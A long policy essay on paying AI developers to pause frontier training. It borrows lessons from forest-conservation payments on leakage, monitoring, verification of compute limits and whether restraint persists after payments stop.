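Leakage happens by relocation when the paid party moves the activity somewhere the contract doesn't cover. A farmer paid to protect one wood might clear another, and a developer paid not to train might hand the training run to a partner company. Leakage happens through the market when others respond to the shortage. If a protected forest stops supplying timber, the price rises and owners outside the contract cut more trees. Similarly, a rival developer might train a model for the customers that the paid developer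 would have served.

A fund can limit relocation by drafting the contract broadly, because it knows whom to watch. It has much less control over market leakage, which depends on how producers and buyers respond to prices. Economists measure these responses with *elasticities*. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut back. For a small project:

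> leakage = others' supply elasticity ÷ (others' supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose the elasticities of supply and demand are 1 and 0.5, and a contract removes 1.5 percent of the timber on the market. The price rises by 1 percent, so other owners supply 1 percent more and buyers use 0.5 percent less. The other owners have replaced two-thirds of the missing timber, so leakage is 67 percent.

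Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, derive a fuller formula that accounts for the size of the programme. A large programme leaves fewer producers outside it to replace the lost supply. With the same elasticities, their formula gives leakage of 50 percent if the programme covers half of the original supply, and 29 percent if it covers four-fifths. Leakage therefore matters even when a project is too small to affect the market much. A small project displaces little timber in total, but that timber is a larger share of what the project saved than in a large programme.

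Leakage is lower if buyers can't easily switch suppliers. If timber from outside a small project is only half as good a substitute, leakage falls from 67 to 33 percent. This effect is unlikely to reduce an AI fund's leakage much, because many customers can move from one developer's model to another's within days.

### Why forest estimates vary so much

In the 1990s the US government sharply reduced logging in federal forests in the Pacific Northwest, mainly to protect endangered species. Murray and colleagues report an estimate of how much of the lost timber came from elsewhere. Federal harvests in the western states fell by about 2,067 million board feet a year, and other owners responded by cutting more:

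| Area counted | Extra timber cut (million board feet a year) | Share of the reduction replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Private land in the western states | 895 | 43% |
| All of the United States | 1,194 | 58% |
| United States and Canada | 1,744 | 84% |

Someone who looked only at the western states would have missed about half the leakage. The formula predicts 87 percent for North America, close to the estimate of 84 percent, but this is a weak test because the formula's elasticities came from the same statistical model as the estimate.

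The amount of logging that moves elsewhere can also be a poor guide to the harm it does there. *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry* criticises widely cited estimates of displaced harvests for ignoring how forests change over time. In a simulation of American forests and farms, Murray and colleagues found that protecting old trees in the western part of the Pacific Northwest caused carbon leakage of only 16 percent, partly because logging moved to younger forests that held less carbon. Protecting forests in the south-central states caused leakage of 68 percent, partly because some of the logging moved to forests that held more carbon. When they simulated protecting land that farmers would have cleared, leakage ranged from 9 percent in the eastern part of the Pacific Northwest to 92 percent in the Great Lakes states.

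The same effect occurs with Brazilian soy. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* estimates that when soy traders refuse to buy from newly cleared land, clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancels 43 to 50 percent of the benefit. Leakage to other countries is less than 3 percent, because the soy production that leaves Brazil moves to existing American farmland.

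A fund paying for AI restraint would need to know who would train instead and how much they would train. If a careless developer replaced a careful one, the danger could rise even if total training fell. Balmford, Ball and colleagues describe an equivalent risk in conservation in *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak*. They calculate that returning British farmland to nature could harm wildlife overall if Britain replaced the lost crops with imports from countries that have more species to lose.

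Combining payments with charges can reduce leakage. In Murray and colleagues' simulation, 18 to 43 percent of the benefit leaked when a programme planted trees on farmland in a single region. Leakage was 7 to 17 percent under a national policy that paid landowners for new forest and charged them for clearing existing forest, because the charge discouraged owners from clearing land elsewhere. A government could similarly pay some developers to wait and charge any others within its jurisdiction for large training runs.

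### Why local studies find so little

Researchers usually look for leakage near the land that a programme protects. In *Forest Conservation and Slippage*, Alix-Garcia, Shapiro and Sims (2012) studied a Mexican programme that paid owners about $27 to $36 per hectare a year to keep forest. It roughly halved clearing on enrolled land, but owners could enrol part of their property and clear the rest. The researchers compared the unenrolled parts of communal properties with similar land whose owners had also applied to the programme. On average, clearing that moved elsewhere cancelled about 4 percent of the benefit.

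Results varied widely around that average. In the poorest quarter of communal properties, extra clearing outside the enrolled area outweighed the forest saved inside it. In the wealthiest quarter, clearing fell outside the enrolled area as well as inside it. Alix-Garcia and colleagues suggest that poor households used the payments to buy seeds and fertiliser they couldn't have borrowed money for, and so farmed more land. A payment could similarly let a developer that is short of capital buy chips for work the contract doesn't cover.

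The study also found signs of market leakage in places with few roads, where a shortage is more likely to affect local prices. Where many nearby owners had enrolled, forest loss within five kilometres was about 1.1 percentage points higher over three years. This evidence is weaker because the heavily enrolled areas may have differed in other ways. Where roads are good, a price rise spreads across a much larger market and is harder to detect.

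In the Ugandan trial, which roughly halved tree loss in the villages offered payments, Jayachandran and colleagues found no evidence of leakage nearby. Their satellite images covered whole villages, so any trees that owners cut on other plots in the village counted against the programme. Villages without payments didn't lose more trees if they were closer to villages offered payments, and they didn't report more visits from timber dealers. But the region sells timber and charcoal to the rest of Uganda, and the trial couldn't measure clearing elsewhere in the country. The researchers thought the programme was too small to affect national prices much, but expected price effects to matter if it expanded.

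A price change too small to notice can still cancel most of a programme's benefit. The trial saved about 330 hectares of tree cover across its 60 villages. If leakage were 67 percent, as in the earlier example, owners elsewhere would clear about 220 more hectares. Spread over 10,000 villages, that would be about 220 square metres per village, far too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Some of the extra clearing might also happen in the comparison villages, which would make the programme look slightly more effective than it was.

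Researchers therefore have to estimate most market leakage with economic models, and Balmford and colleagues warn that the inputs are hard to determine. They recommend treating precise estimates with caution and focusing on preventing leakage, for example by helping farmers grow more on the land they already use. They also suggest looking closely at any project with almost no reported loss of production, because it may have protected land that nobody was going to use instead of preventing leakage.

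### Competition to be first

Nobody has measured the formula's elasticities for frontier training. The supply elasticity could be low for some months, because rivals need time to obtain chips, and much higher over several years. If the demand elasticity were 1, a supply elasticity of 0.2 would give leakage of 17 percent, and an elasticity of 2 would give 67 percent.

The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a developer can train a model once and serve it to any number of customers, whereas replacing a lost ton of timber means cutting down another tree. If a rival was already training a similar model, it wouldn't need to do an extra run when the paid developer stopped. Leakage measured in training runs would be zero, but an equally capable model would still arrive, perhaps only slightly later.

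The more important question is whether a rival speeds up or slows down when one developer stops. Gan examines this in a model of three companies competing for commercial leadership. The model runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival to a commercial prize by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any of the companies wipes out the value of all three.

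A company will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by enough to make up for what the company loses. Gan calculates the reduction it requires:

> required reduction per month = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much finishing early improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5, the total is about 8.3 percent a month. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this. The other 0.75 points are three times the discount rate, because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

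A rule that sets the same pace for every company removes both problems. One company will win the prize however slowly they all go, and the rule reflects all the danger to the industry. Another month of delay is therefore justified if it reduces the danger by just 0.25 percent. When the companies race, they use half their compute for capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them, they use only 0.06 percent of their compute for this research, take 69 months and have a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

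Gan then makes one company slow down and lets the other two respond:

| Compute the restrained company uses for capability research | Rivals' response | Catastrophe risk if one company slows | Catastrophe risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | Fall from 50% to 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | Fall from 50% to 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | Fall from 50% to 46% | 68% | 52% |

One company's restraint achieves only 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three, mainly because the other two are still racing. These rivals slow down slightly in response, so leakage in the usual sense is negative. In the strictest case, the risk would be about 61 percent if the rivals carried on at their original pace, and their response lowers it to 57 percent.

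With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to one company's restraint by speeding up. When one company drops back, each rival has a better chance of winning, so improving its odds further adds proportionally less to the value of its business. But the contest between the two remaining companies also becomes closer, which makes speed more useful. In Gan's model, the first effect is stronger if the prize is large compared with the value each company keeps whether or not it wins. The two effects balance in the baseline, so a small amount of restraint by one company has no effect on its rivals.

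New entrants would make the race worse. With four companies instead of three, each uses 95 percent of its compute for capability research, the most the model allows. This result assumes that adding a company doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each extra company adds danger, the companies may use less compute for capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A fund that stopped one developer and attracted two new ones could therefore leave the public in more danger.

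Gan's results illustrate a scenario based on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies would use half their compute for capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent rather than 75, a common rule would reduce it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

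The model also leaves out two effects that matter for leakage. Companies don't consider income from customers during the race, so rivals have no reason to speed up to serve the paid developer's customers. In the baseline, companies don't learn from each other's work, so stopping one doesn't deprive the others of anything to copy.

### How followers depend on the leaders

Developers behind the frontier often benefit from the work of those ahead. They can copy published methods, steal unpublished ones, or use *distillation*, training a model on a stronger one's answers. If the leaders stop training, followers have less to learn from, so a paid pause could also slow companies that received no money.

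The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted, China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months. By that estimate, if the gap is six months, the pause would roughly halve Chinese developers' speed.

Suppose every leading developer stops for 12 months and only one follower continues. The table assumes that the frontier would otherwise have advanced steadily. It shows how many months behind schedule the frontier would be at the end of the pause, for the smallest and largest gaps in the AI Futures Project's range.

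| Follower's initial gap | Follower keeps its full speed | Follower slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months |

In a twelve-month pause, a follower that starts four months behind and keeps its full speed catches up after four months, then advances the frontier for the remaining eight. At half speed, it takes eight months to catch up and adds only two months' worth of progress to the frontier in the remaining four. If it starts eight months behind and slows to half speed, it doesn't catch up before the pause ends.

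The fund would get this benefit only if all the leaders stopped. If one kept training, followers could learn from its models instead. Some followers might also respond to a pause by spending more on their own research, especially if customers and investors expected them to take the lead.

The AI Futures Project adds that slowing down could even increase the American lead at the most dangerous stage. American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined government, so a very advanced system might reach China soon after it was built. A paid pause could give developers time to improve their security first.

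Copying can also reduce the incentive to race. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real companies release their work late and keep much of it private, so they can still gain an advantage by moving faster. Publication would also help foreign competitors, which Gan's model doesn't include.

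### Where the chips and researchers go

A developer that stops training has spare chips, and the companies most eager to rent them may be its rivals. If the contract allows such rentals, the fund could pay a developer not to train while its chips train a competitor's model. Rental income reduces the payment the developer needs, so the cheapest contract for the fund may also have the most leakage.

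The contract could let the developer use those chips only to run its own existing models for customers. A rival could still use those models to write code or generate training data, but this would be less useful to it than renting the chips directly. If the developer also cancels orders for new chips, the manufacturer could sell them to others, and might sell all of them while chips are scarce. Harstad's coalition faced the same problem when it burned less fuel and other countries burned more.

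Researchers can also move to other developers. Many of those who leave one frontier developer already join another, and ambitious researchers may be reluctant to spend a year without training new models. A contract could require the developer to keep them on full pay and offer them safety research, but it couldn't force them to stay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who left would take their experience with them, including knowledge of which experiments had failed.

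The fund could measure some of this movement by tracking large chip sales, data-centre leases and the new employers of senior researchers. It could then withhold part of the payment if chips or whole teams moved to companies outside the scheme. This would deter developers from arranging such moves, but would also punish them for resignations they couldn't prevent.

Some people who want a frontier company to shut down think its example would persuade governments and rivals to take the danger more seriously. That would be another form of negative leakage. A paid shutdown would probably be less persuasive, because observers could conclude the company had stopped for the money.

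### Contracts that need every signature

A contract that takes effect only if all the leading developers sign is the most direct way to prevent leakage between them, and it can also be much cheaper than paying one developer to stop alone.

Its main weakness is that every developer has a veto. Suppose a pause is worth $60 billion to the fund and five developers would each accept $5 billion. Once four have agreed at that price, the fund would still gain by paying the fifth anything less than $40 billion. Each developer therefore wants to sign last. The fund could reduce this problem by offering everyone the same price with a fixed deadline, but developers might expect a better offer if they let the deadline pass. A single price would also have to satisfy the most reluctant developer, so the fund would overpay the others.

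Even without deliberate delay, getting every signature is difficult. If each of five developers has an independent 90 percent chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 59 percent. If the contract needs only four signatures, the chance that it takes effect rises to 92 percent. But each developer would then hope to be the one that stays out, since it could keep training while its rivals waited.

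The fund could discourage outsiders from training by releasing all signatories from the contract if an outsider starts a large training run. The outsider would then lose the advantage of training alone and might prefer to stay below the limit. Signatories would also need less compensation, since they wouldn't have to stand by while a rival pulled ahead. But a single company could then end the whole pause. The AI Futures Project notes a similar weakness in voluntary agreements to limit risk, where one company's defection could send all the others back to racing.

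Payments can make such an agreement more stable by giving each developer something to lose. In Gan's model, companies wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule, because each could improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up again. The fund would have to hold back enough money to outweigh that gain, and its inspectors would have to find a secret training run before the developer benefits from it.

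Which developers the fund should count as leading depends on how long the pause lasts. A follower four months behind might take four to eight months to catch up with developers that had stopped. A four-month contract could therefore cover only the companies at the frontier, but a one-year contract would probably have to include the best Chinese developers too. If China's government refused to let them sign, the fund could avoid most of the leakage by buying a shorter pause, though developers are also more likely to take a short pause without being paid.

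## What it takes to check that no run took place

The payer needs to know that no developer that signs is training in secret. Satellites can show where trees have disappeared but not what a data centre's chips are doing, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a minor supplement to evidence from the chips and the people who work with them.

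### What forest monitoring costs

A REDD+ country uses satellites to measure how much forest it has lost, and field crews measure trees in sample plots to estimate how much carbon each hectare held. Both measurements contain errors. *Rainforest protection with contrary effects* (Köhl, Mundhenk and Neupane, 2019) gives the example of Fiji, where the margin of error ran from 850,000 to 2.3 million tons of carbon dioxide. A country has to use the end of the range that earns it the fewest credits. At the going price of $5 a ton, the difference between the two ends was worth about $7 million. Better measurements would narrow the range but cost more, and a country that has never cleared much forest may spend more on measuring than it earns from credits.

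Individual projects budget very little for monitoring. *Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation (REDD+)* (Rendón Thompson, Paavola and colleagues, 2013) examined six projects in the Peruvian Amazon and found that monitoring averaged $0.12 per hectare a year. That was a fifth of what the projects spent on setting up, operating and monitoring, though the share ranged from nothing to 66 percent. About half of the cost data were planned rather than actual spending, and the researchers expected the true costs to be higher. The Ugandan programme paid owners $28 per hectare, over 200 times as much, but its small, scattered plots are more expensive to monitor than one large reserve.

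In Uganda, the conservation charity that ran the programme used its own employees for the spot checks. According to J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services to Enhance Conservation*, the average owner could earn up to $56 a year, while a single large tree sold for $20 to $40. Selling two or three trees could bring in as much as a year of payments, so owners had a reason to cheat if they didn't expect to be checked.

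### What a contract could count

The hypothetical $2 billion contract relies on counting the operations in a training run. A fund could instead count a developer's chips, track how the developer divides its compute, or test its finished models.

| What the contract counts | How inspectors could check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a run | Compare training records with what the chips could have done | Many smaller runs, and further training of old models |
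| Chips owned | Count them and follow deliveries | Rented chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Share of compute for each use | Examine logs and sample the work | Data that an existing model produces for later training |
| Capability of models | Test each model | Models still in training, and dangers that nobody tests for |

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a limit on total operations because it is objective and applies before a dangerous model exists. But the contract has to define which operations count toward the same total. Ten runs of 2 × 10²⁶ operations each stay under a limit of 10²⁷, although together they use twice that much. This may not matter if the runs produce ten unrelated small models, but it does if each run continues training the same model. The limit should therefore apply to the combined training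 of a model and its predecessors.

Counting chips avoids this problem, because a cluster's speed limits how much work it can do before the contract ends. Some proposals mention a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at 40 percent of that speed would take more than nine months to perform 10²⁷ operations, whatever the developer called the work. But a cap on chips also limits how many customers the developer can serve.

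A rule about shares of compute, such as the AI Futures Project's 5 percent limit on capability research, requires inspectors to judge what the compute is used for. A model answering customers' questions does much the same computing as one writing training data for its successor, so inspectors would have to find out where the output went.

Capability is closest to what the payer cares about, but nobody can test a model's capability before it is trained. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore use broad capability tests to adjust the compute limit. If a new model trained with a tenth of the compute matched an older one, regulators would know that the limit had become too loose.

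### How inspectors could examine a data centre

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is, and then look for undeclared chips or computing time. Their survey, which draws on 18 expert interviews, covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It describes six sources of evidence, each of which could eventually verify compliance independently of the others.

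| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Many existing chips may need replacing |
| Network devices | Equipment compares the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use shows how much computing took place, and a trusted computer repeats samples of it | Needs separate trusted computers |
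| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | A few loyal staff may keep a secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | States gather evidence themselves | Outsiders can't easily check it |

How precise inspectors need to be depends on the limit. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips like those in the invented contract, which together can perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for these operations only to within 10 percent, about 2 × 10²⁵ a month remain unexplained. At that rate, it would take four years to add up to a run of 10²⁷ operations, or five months for a developer with a million chips.

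The contract could copy the rule for Fiji's forests and count unexplained operations against the developer. The developer would then have a reason to keep good records, and the fund wouldn't have to prove that a secret run had taken place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges for any AI agreement.

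Some checks could start quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, if data centres let them in. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs and code without waiting for new hardware. Baker and colleagues agree that methods based on staff need little preparation, but are unsure how well they would work. They also expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers improve them. A data centre that outsiders can fully verify is still only a recommendation from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

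Inspectors' wages would be a small part of the cost. Employing 100 inspectors at $500,000 each a year would cost $50 million, or 2.5 percent of a $2 billion contract. The bigger problem for developers is that inspection could expose their secrets. An inspector who reads several competitors' code could carry ideas between them, and each extra person with access gives spies another way in. Baker and colleagues therefore favour systems that let inspectors check whether a rule has been broken without seeing the underlying data. A developer that had volunteered for inspection might accept more exposure than a rival state would, but it would want to be paid for it.

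### Two plans for a verified halt

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at MIRI, an institute that wants a worldwide halt. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The treaty would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

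Governments would enforce the limits by tracing existing chips through sales records, electricity use and intelligence, and by following new ones from the few factories that make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speeds assumed for the invented contract, 16 chips would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only nine days to perform 10²². The cluster rule would therefore help enforce the ban much more than it would help enforce the approval requirement for smaller runs.

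The treaty also restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating easier. Regulators would check this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because a researcher can develop an idea without using many chips. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

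In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a less restrictive plan that it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China keep developing AI under joint limits, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its chips and moves them to licensed data centres that the other can audit.

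*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to be able to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Preparing the technology to monitor the data centres would take another one or two years. The group estimates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, but *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

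The missing chips would matter more to a fund that had promised its donors no large runs than to a country. A country can tolerate some hidden training if its rival can't gain a decisive lead from it, but a single hidden run would breach the invented contract. In the earlier invented example of 20 million advanced chips, 1.5 percent is 300,000, and 200,000 would be enough to exceed the contract's limit in 90 days, though chips scattered among many owners would be far less useful.

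One commenter on the announcement objected that limits on data centres wouldn't stop researchers from discovering a far more efficient way to train AI. The commenter wanted the American and Chinese governments to monitor each other's laboratories and restrict publication. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could secretly use it.

### How compute limits lose force

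*The Closing Window* (Barnett, MIRI, August 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Better training methods are one of the main ways, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today.

| | Threefold improvement a year | Sixtyfold improvement a year |
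|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, developers could train the same model within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in less than two years. Even at the slower rate, a developer could obey a fixed limit of 10²⁷ throughout a 12-month contract and still end up with a model whose training would have exceeded that limit at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise limits regularly. A fund would find it hard to tighten a contract after signing, but it could agree in advance on a limit that fell every quarter.

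Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research itself if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. That would be much harder if AI systems could do the research, because regulators could no longer focus on a small number of human experts.

Other developments would weaken the limits. Developers may learn to train one model across many small clusters, or to get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer. Chips may also spread to places where nobody can track them.

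Barnett argues that it is far easier to prevent a dangerous model than to control one. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, and a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. A payer could therefore be much more certain that a developer had kept a promise not to train a model than a promise not to use one it had already trained.

If governments can't trust any monitoring method, Barnett proposes, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would be easy to verify but would end the developer's sales. A fund could then have to replace up to $68 billion of revenue a year for a company of Anthropic's size, compared with an estimated payment of $4 billion to $7 billion for a shared pause in which sales continued. Reliable ways to distinguish training from serving customers could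 therefore save a fund much more than they cost.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries considering a joint pause and asks how much monitoring they would be willing to pay for. One country leads the other by six months, and either may be tempted to advance secretly while the other waits.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being stopped gets 3.2, and the one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both are back in the race. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an advance. Two conditions have to hold:

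> monitoring needed = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ months available to respond
>
> monitoring affordable = (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ cost per unit of monitoring

The natural logarithm (ln) in the first line is 0.383 and measures the temptation to cheat. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs. Under the second line, neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause. At Gan's baseline cost of 27, they can afford 0.056 discoveries a month, which is enough only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond.

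At the start, the follower would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader, which is more than the required 6.9, so the agreement works. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would progress faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

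| Cost of monitoring | Months needed to respond | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.4 | Month 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| Double the baseline | 13.8 | Never begins |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. In the cheapest case, the agreement still holds at month 31.8. By then, too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before development resumes.

These dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration, and there is no evidence for how much governments value winning the race. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, for example, the baseline agreement would hold only until month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement would never begin at the baseline cost, though it could begin at half that cost. The model also assumes that inspectors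 never raise false alarms, and it leaves out the damage from exposing secrets.

Monitoring that deters cheating can still miss most of it. At the start of Gan's example, inspectors have a 32 percent chance of discovering an advance in time. That is enough to deter a country that calculates as the model assumes, because such a country has a lot to lose. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

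An outside fund could help by paying for inspection. Covering half of each country's bill would affect its decisions in the same way as halving the cost. The fund could also reward countries for pausing, but a country that cheated undetected would collect that money too.

### Who appoints the inspectors

A forest project seeking certification usually pays for its own audit, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to please the project, since it may need more audits later. Rendón Thompson and colleagues put the cost of validating a Peruvian project at about $32,400. This incentive may help explain why certifiers accepted deforestation forecasts that had failed their accuracy tests, although weak rules and lack of expertise could also be reasons.

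Having the payer employ the inspectors removes that conflict but creates another, because the payer has an interest in its programme looking successful. The Ugandan charity had this interest, and an AI fund reporting to its donors would too. The trial's main results were more trustworthy because they came from satellite images instead of the charity's spot checks.

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access on terms that the companies help to set. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and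 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements give evaluators much of the access that a paid pause would require. But a developer that stood to lose $2 billion would have a stronger reason than it does now to narrow the scope of an evaluation or replace a critical evaluator. The fund should therefore pay a separate body to choose the inspectors, for a fixed fee that doesn't depend on what they find. The developer could object to an inspector who had worked for a competitor, but it couldn't pick the replacement.

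Inspectors' reports could redact a developer's methods, but they would have to disclose whether a prohibited run had taken place and how much computing remained unexplained. Because the hypothetical contract pays every quarter, inspectors would have to report to the fund before each payment, even if the public version came out months later.

A neutral inspector may not be enough for rival governments. MIRI's treaty leaves the United States and China free to gather their own evidence, and Plan A has each country audit the other's data centres. If the two sets of inspectors disagreed, the fund would need a rule for whether to keep paying. It could hold the disputed instalment in a neutral account until they resolved the question, so that neither country could gain by making an accusation or stalling.

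## Whether a forgone run stays forgone

When the contract ends, each developer can start the run it gave up, even if inspectors have confirmed that every developer kept its promise. Forest programmes often run out of money, so researchers have been able to study what landholders do after the payments stop.

### What happened when forest payments stopped

*What happens after conservation payments stop?* (Carrilho and Wunder, 2023) distinguishes four outcomes. Landholders may go on clearing less than they would have without the programme. They may return to their usual rate, which leaves the forest already saved as a lasting gain. They may clear faster than usual until that gain is gone. Or they may continue past that point and end up with less forest than if nobody had paid them.

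In the Brazilian project that Carrilho and Wunder studied, the saved forest remained after the payments ended. A charity offered 350 households near the Trans-Amazonian Highway up to $725 a year each to clear less forest, which saved about 6.1 hectares per property. The project closed in 2017 after failing to get new funding. By 2019 the households were clearing as fast as they would have without the project, but no faster, so they still had the extra forest. Carrilho and Wunder report that a World Bank evaluation found the same pattern in Uganda.

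The evidence from Guyana is disputed. Norway offered the country $250 million if its annual deforestation stayed below 0.056 percent from 2010 to 2015. In *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) used a synthetic control to estimate that Guyana lost 35 percent less tree cover in those years than it would have without the deal. After the payments ended, Guyana's annual loss more than doubled, and in 2016 it exceeded the synthetic control's.

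Guyana's forestry commission denies that deforestation rebounded. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019) reports that the commission uses sharper satellite images and thinks the researchers mistook trees that died during the 2016 El Niño for clearing. CIFOR, a forestry research centre, gives a deforestation rate of 0.048 percent for 2017, below Norway's limit. Both sets of satellite data show low losses in 2018. It is also unclear how the deal would have restrained gold miners, who cause more than four-fifths of Guyana's deforestation, because little of the money went into projects in the country while the deal lasted.

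The Ecuadorian government's Socio Bosque programme, which pays landowners to keep their forest, unexpectedly stopped paying for two years. *What happens when the money runs out?* (Etchart, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compared 63 enrolled landowners in the Amazon with similar owners who had never joined. The enrolled owners continued to conserve more than the others where the pressure to clear forest was low, but they didn't maintain their conservation near roads, where the pressure was high.

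A related Ecuadorian programme paid highland communities to keep animals off shared grassland, and most households still kept them off after it missed about 18 months of payments. Around two-fifths of them had sold the animals they used to graze there, so grazing there again would have meant buying new ones.

Some American farmland also stayed out of production after payments ended. The Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to replace crops with grass or trees for 10 to 15 years. About 38 percent of the land that left the programme between 1995 and 1997 had not returned to crops by 1997, according to ERS, the research service of the US Department of Agriculture. *Enduring Impacts of Land Retirement Policies* (Roberts and Lubowski, 2007) predicts that if the whole programme had expired in 1997, 42 percent of its land would have stayed out of crops for at least the next year. Land with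 trees was less likely to return to crops than land with native grasses. ERS expected the high crop prices of 2008 to draw more land back into crops.

These figures don't show that the payments had a lasting effect on all of that land. Aspelund and Russo found that many farmers in the programme would have left their land uncropped anyway, and such land would probably also stay uncropped after the payments stopped. Restraint that continues after payments end can therefore be a sign that the payments had little effect.

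The worst result comes from Sumatra, where a project paid villages to conserve forest from 2000 to 2003 and had no detectable effect at the time. *Impermanence and failure* (Erbaugh, 2022) found that by 2016 the paid villages had lost more forest than the most similar unpaid villages outside the national park, and that larger payments predicted greater losses. The paid villages had joined voluntarily, so they may have differed from the unpaid ones in ways the study couldn't measure.

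Conservation tended to last where clearing land was barely profitable or where people had made it expensive to resume. Neither is true of a developer that has only postponed a run, because its next model is still valuable and it still has the staff and data centres to train it.

### Insuring stored carbon

Carbon markets have tried to deal with impermanence because companies use forest credits to justify burning fossil fuels. The resulting carbon dioxide affects the atmosphere for hundreds to thousands of years, while a protected forest can burn at any time. California requires the carbon behind forest credits in its carbon market to stay stored for 100 years, and it backs this requirement with a *buffer pool*, a reserve of credits that nobody can sell.

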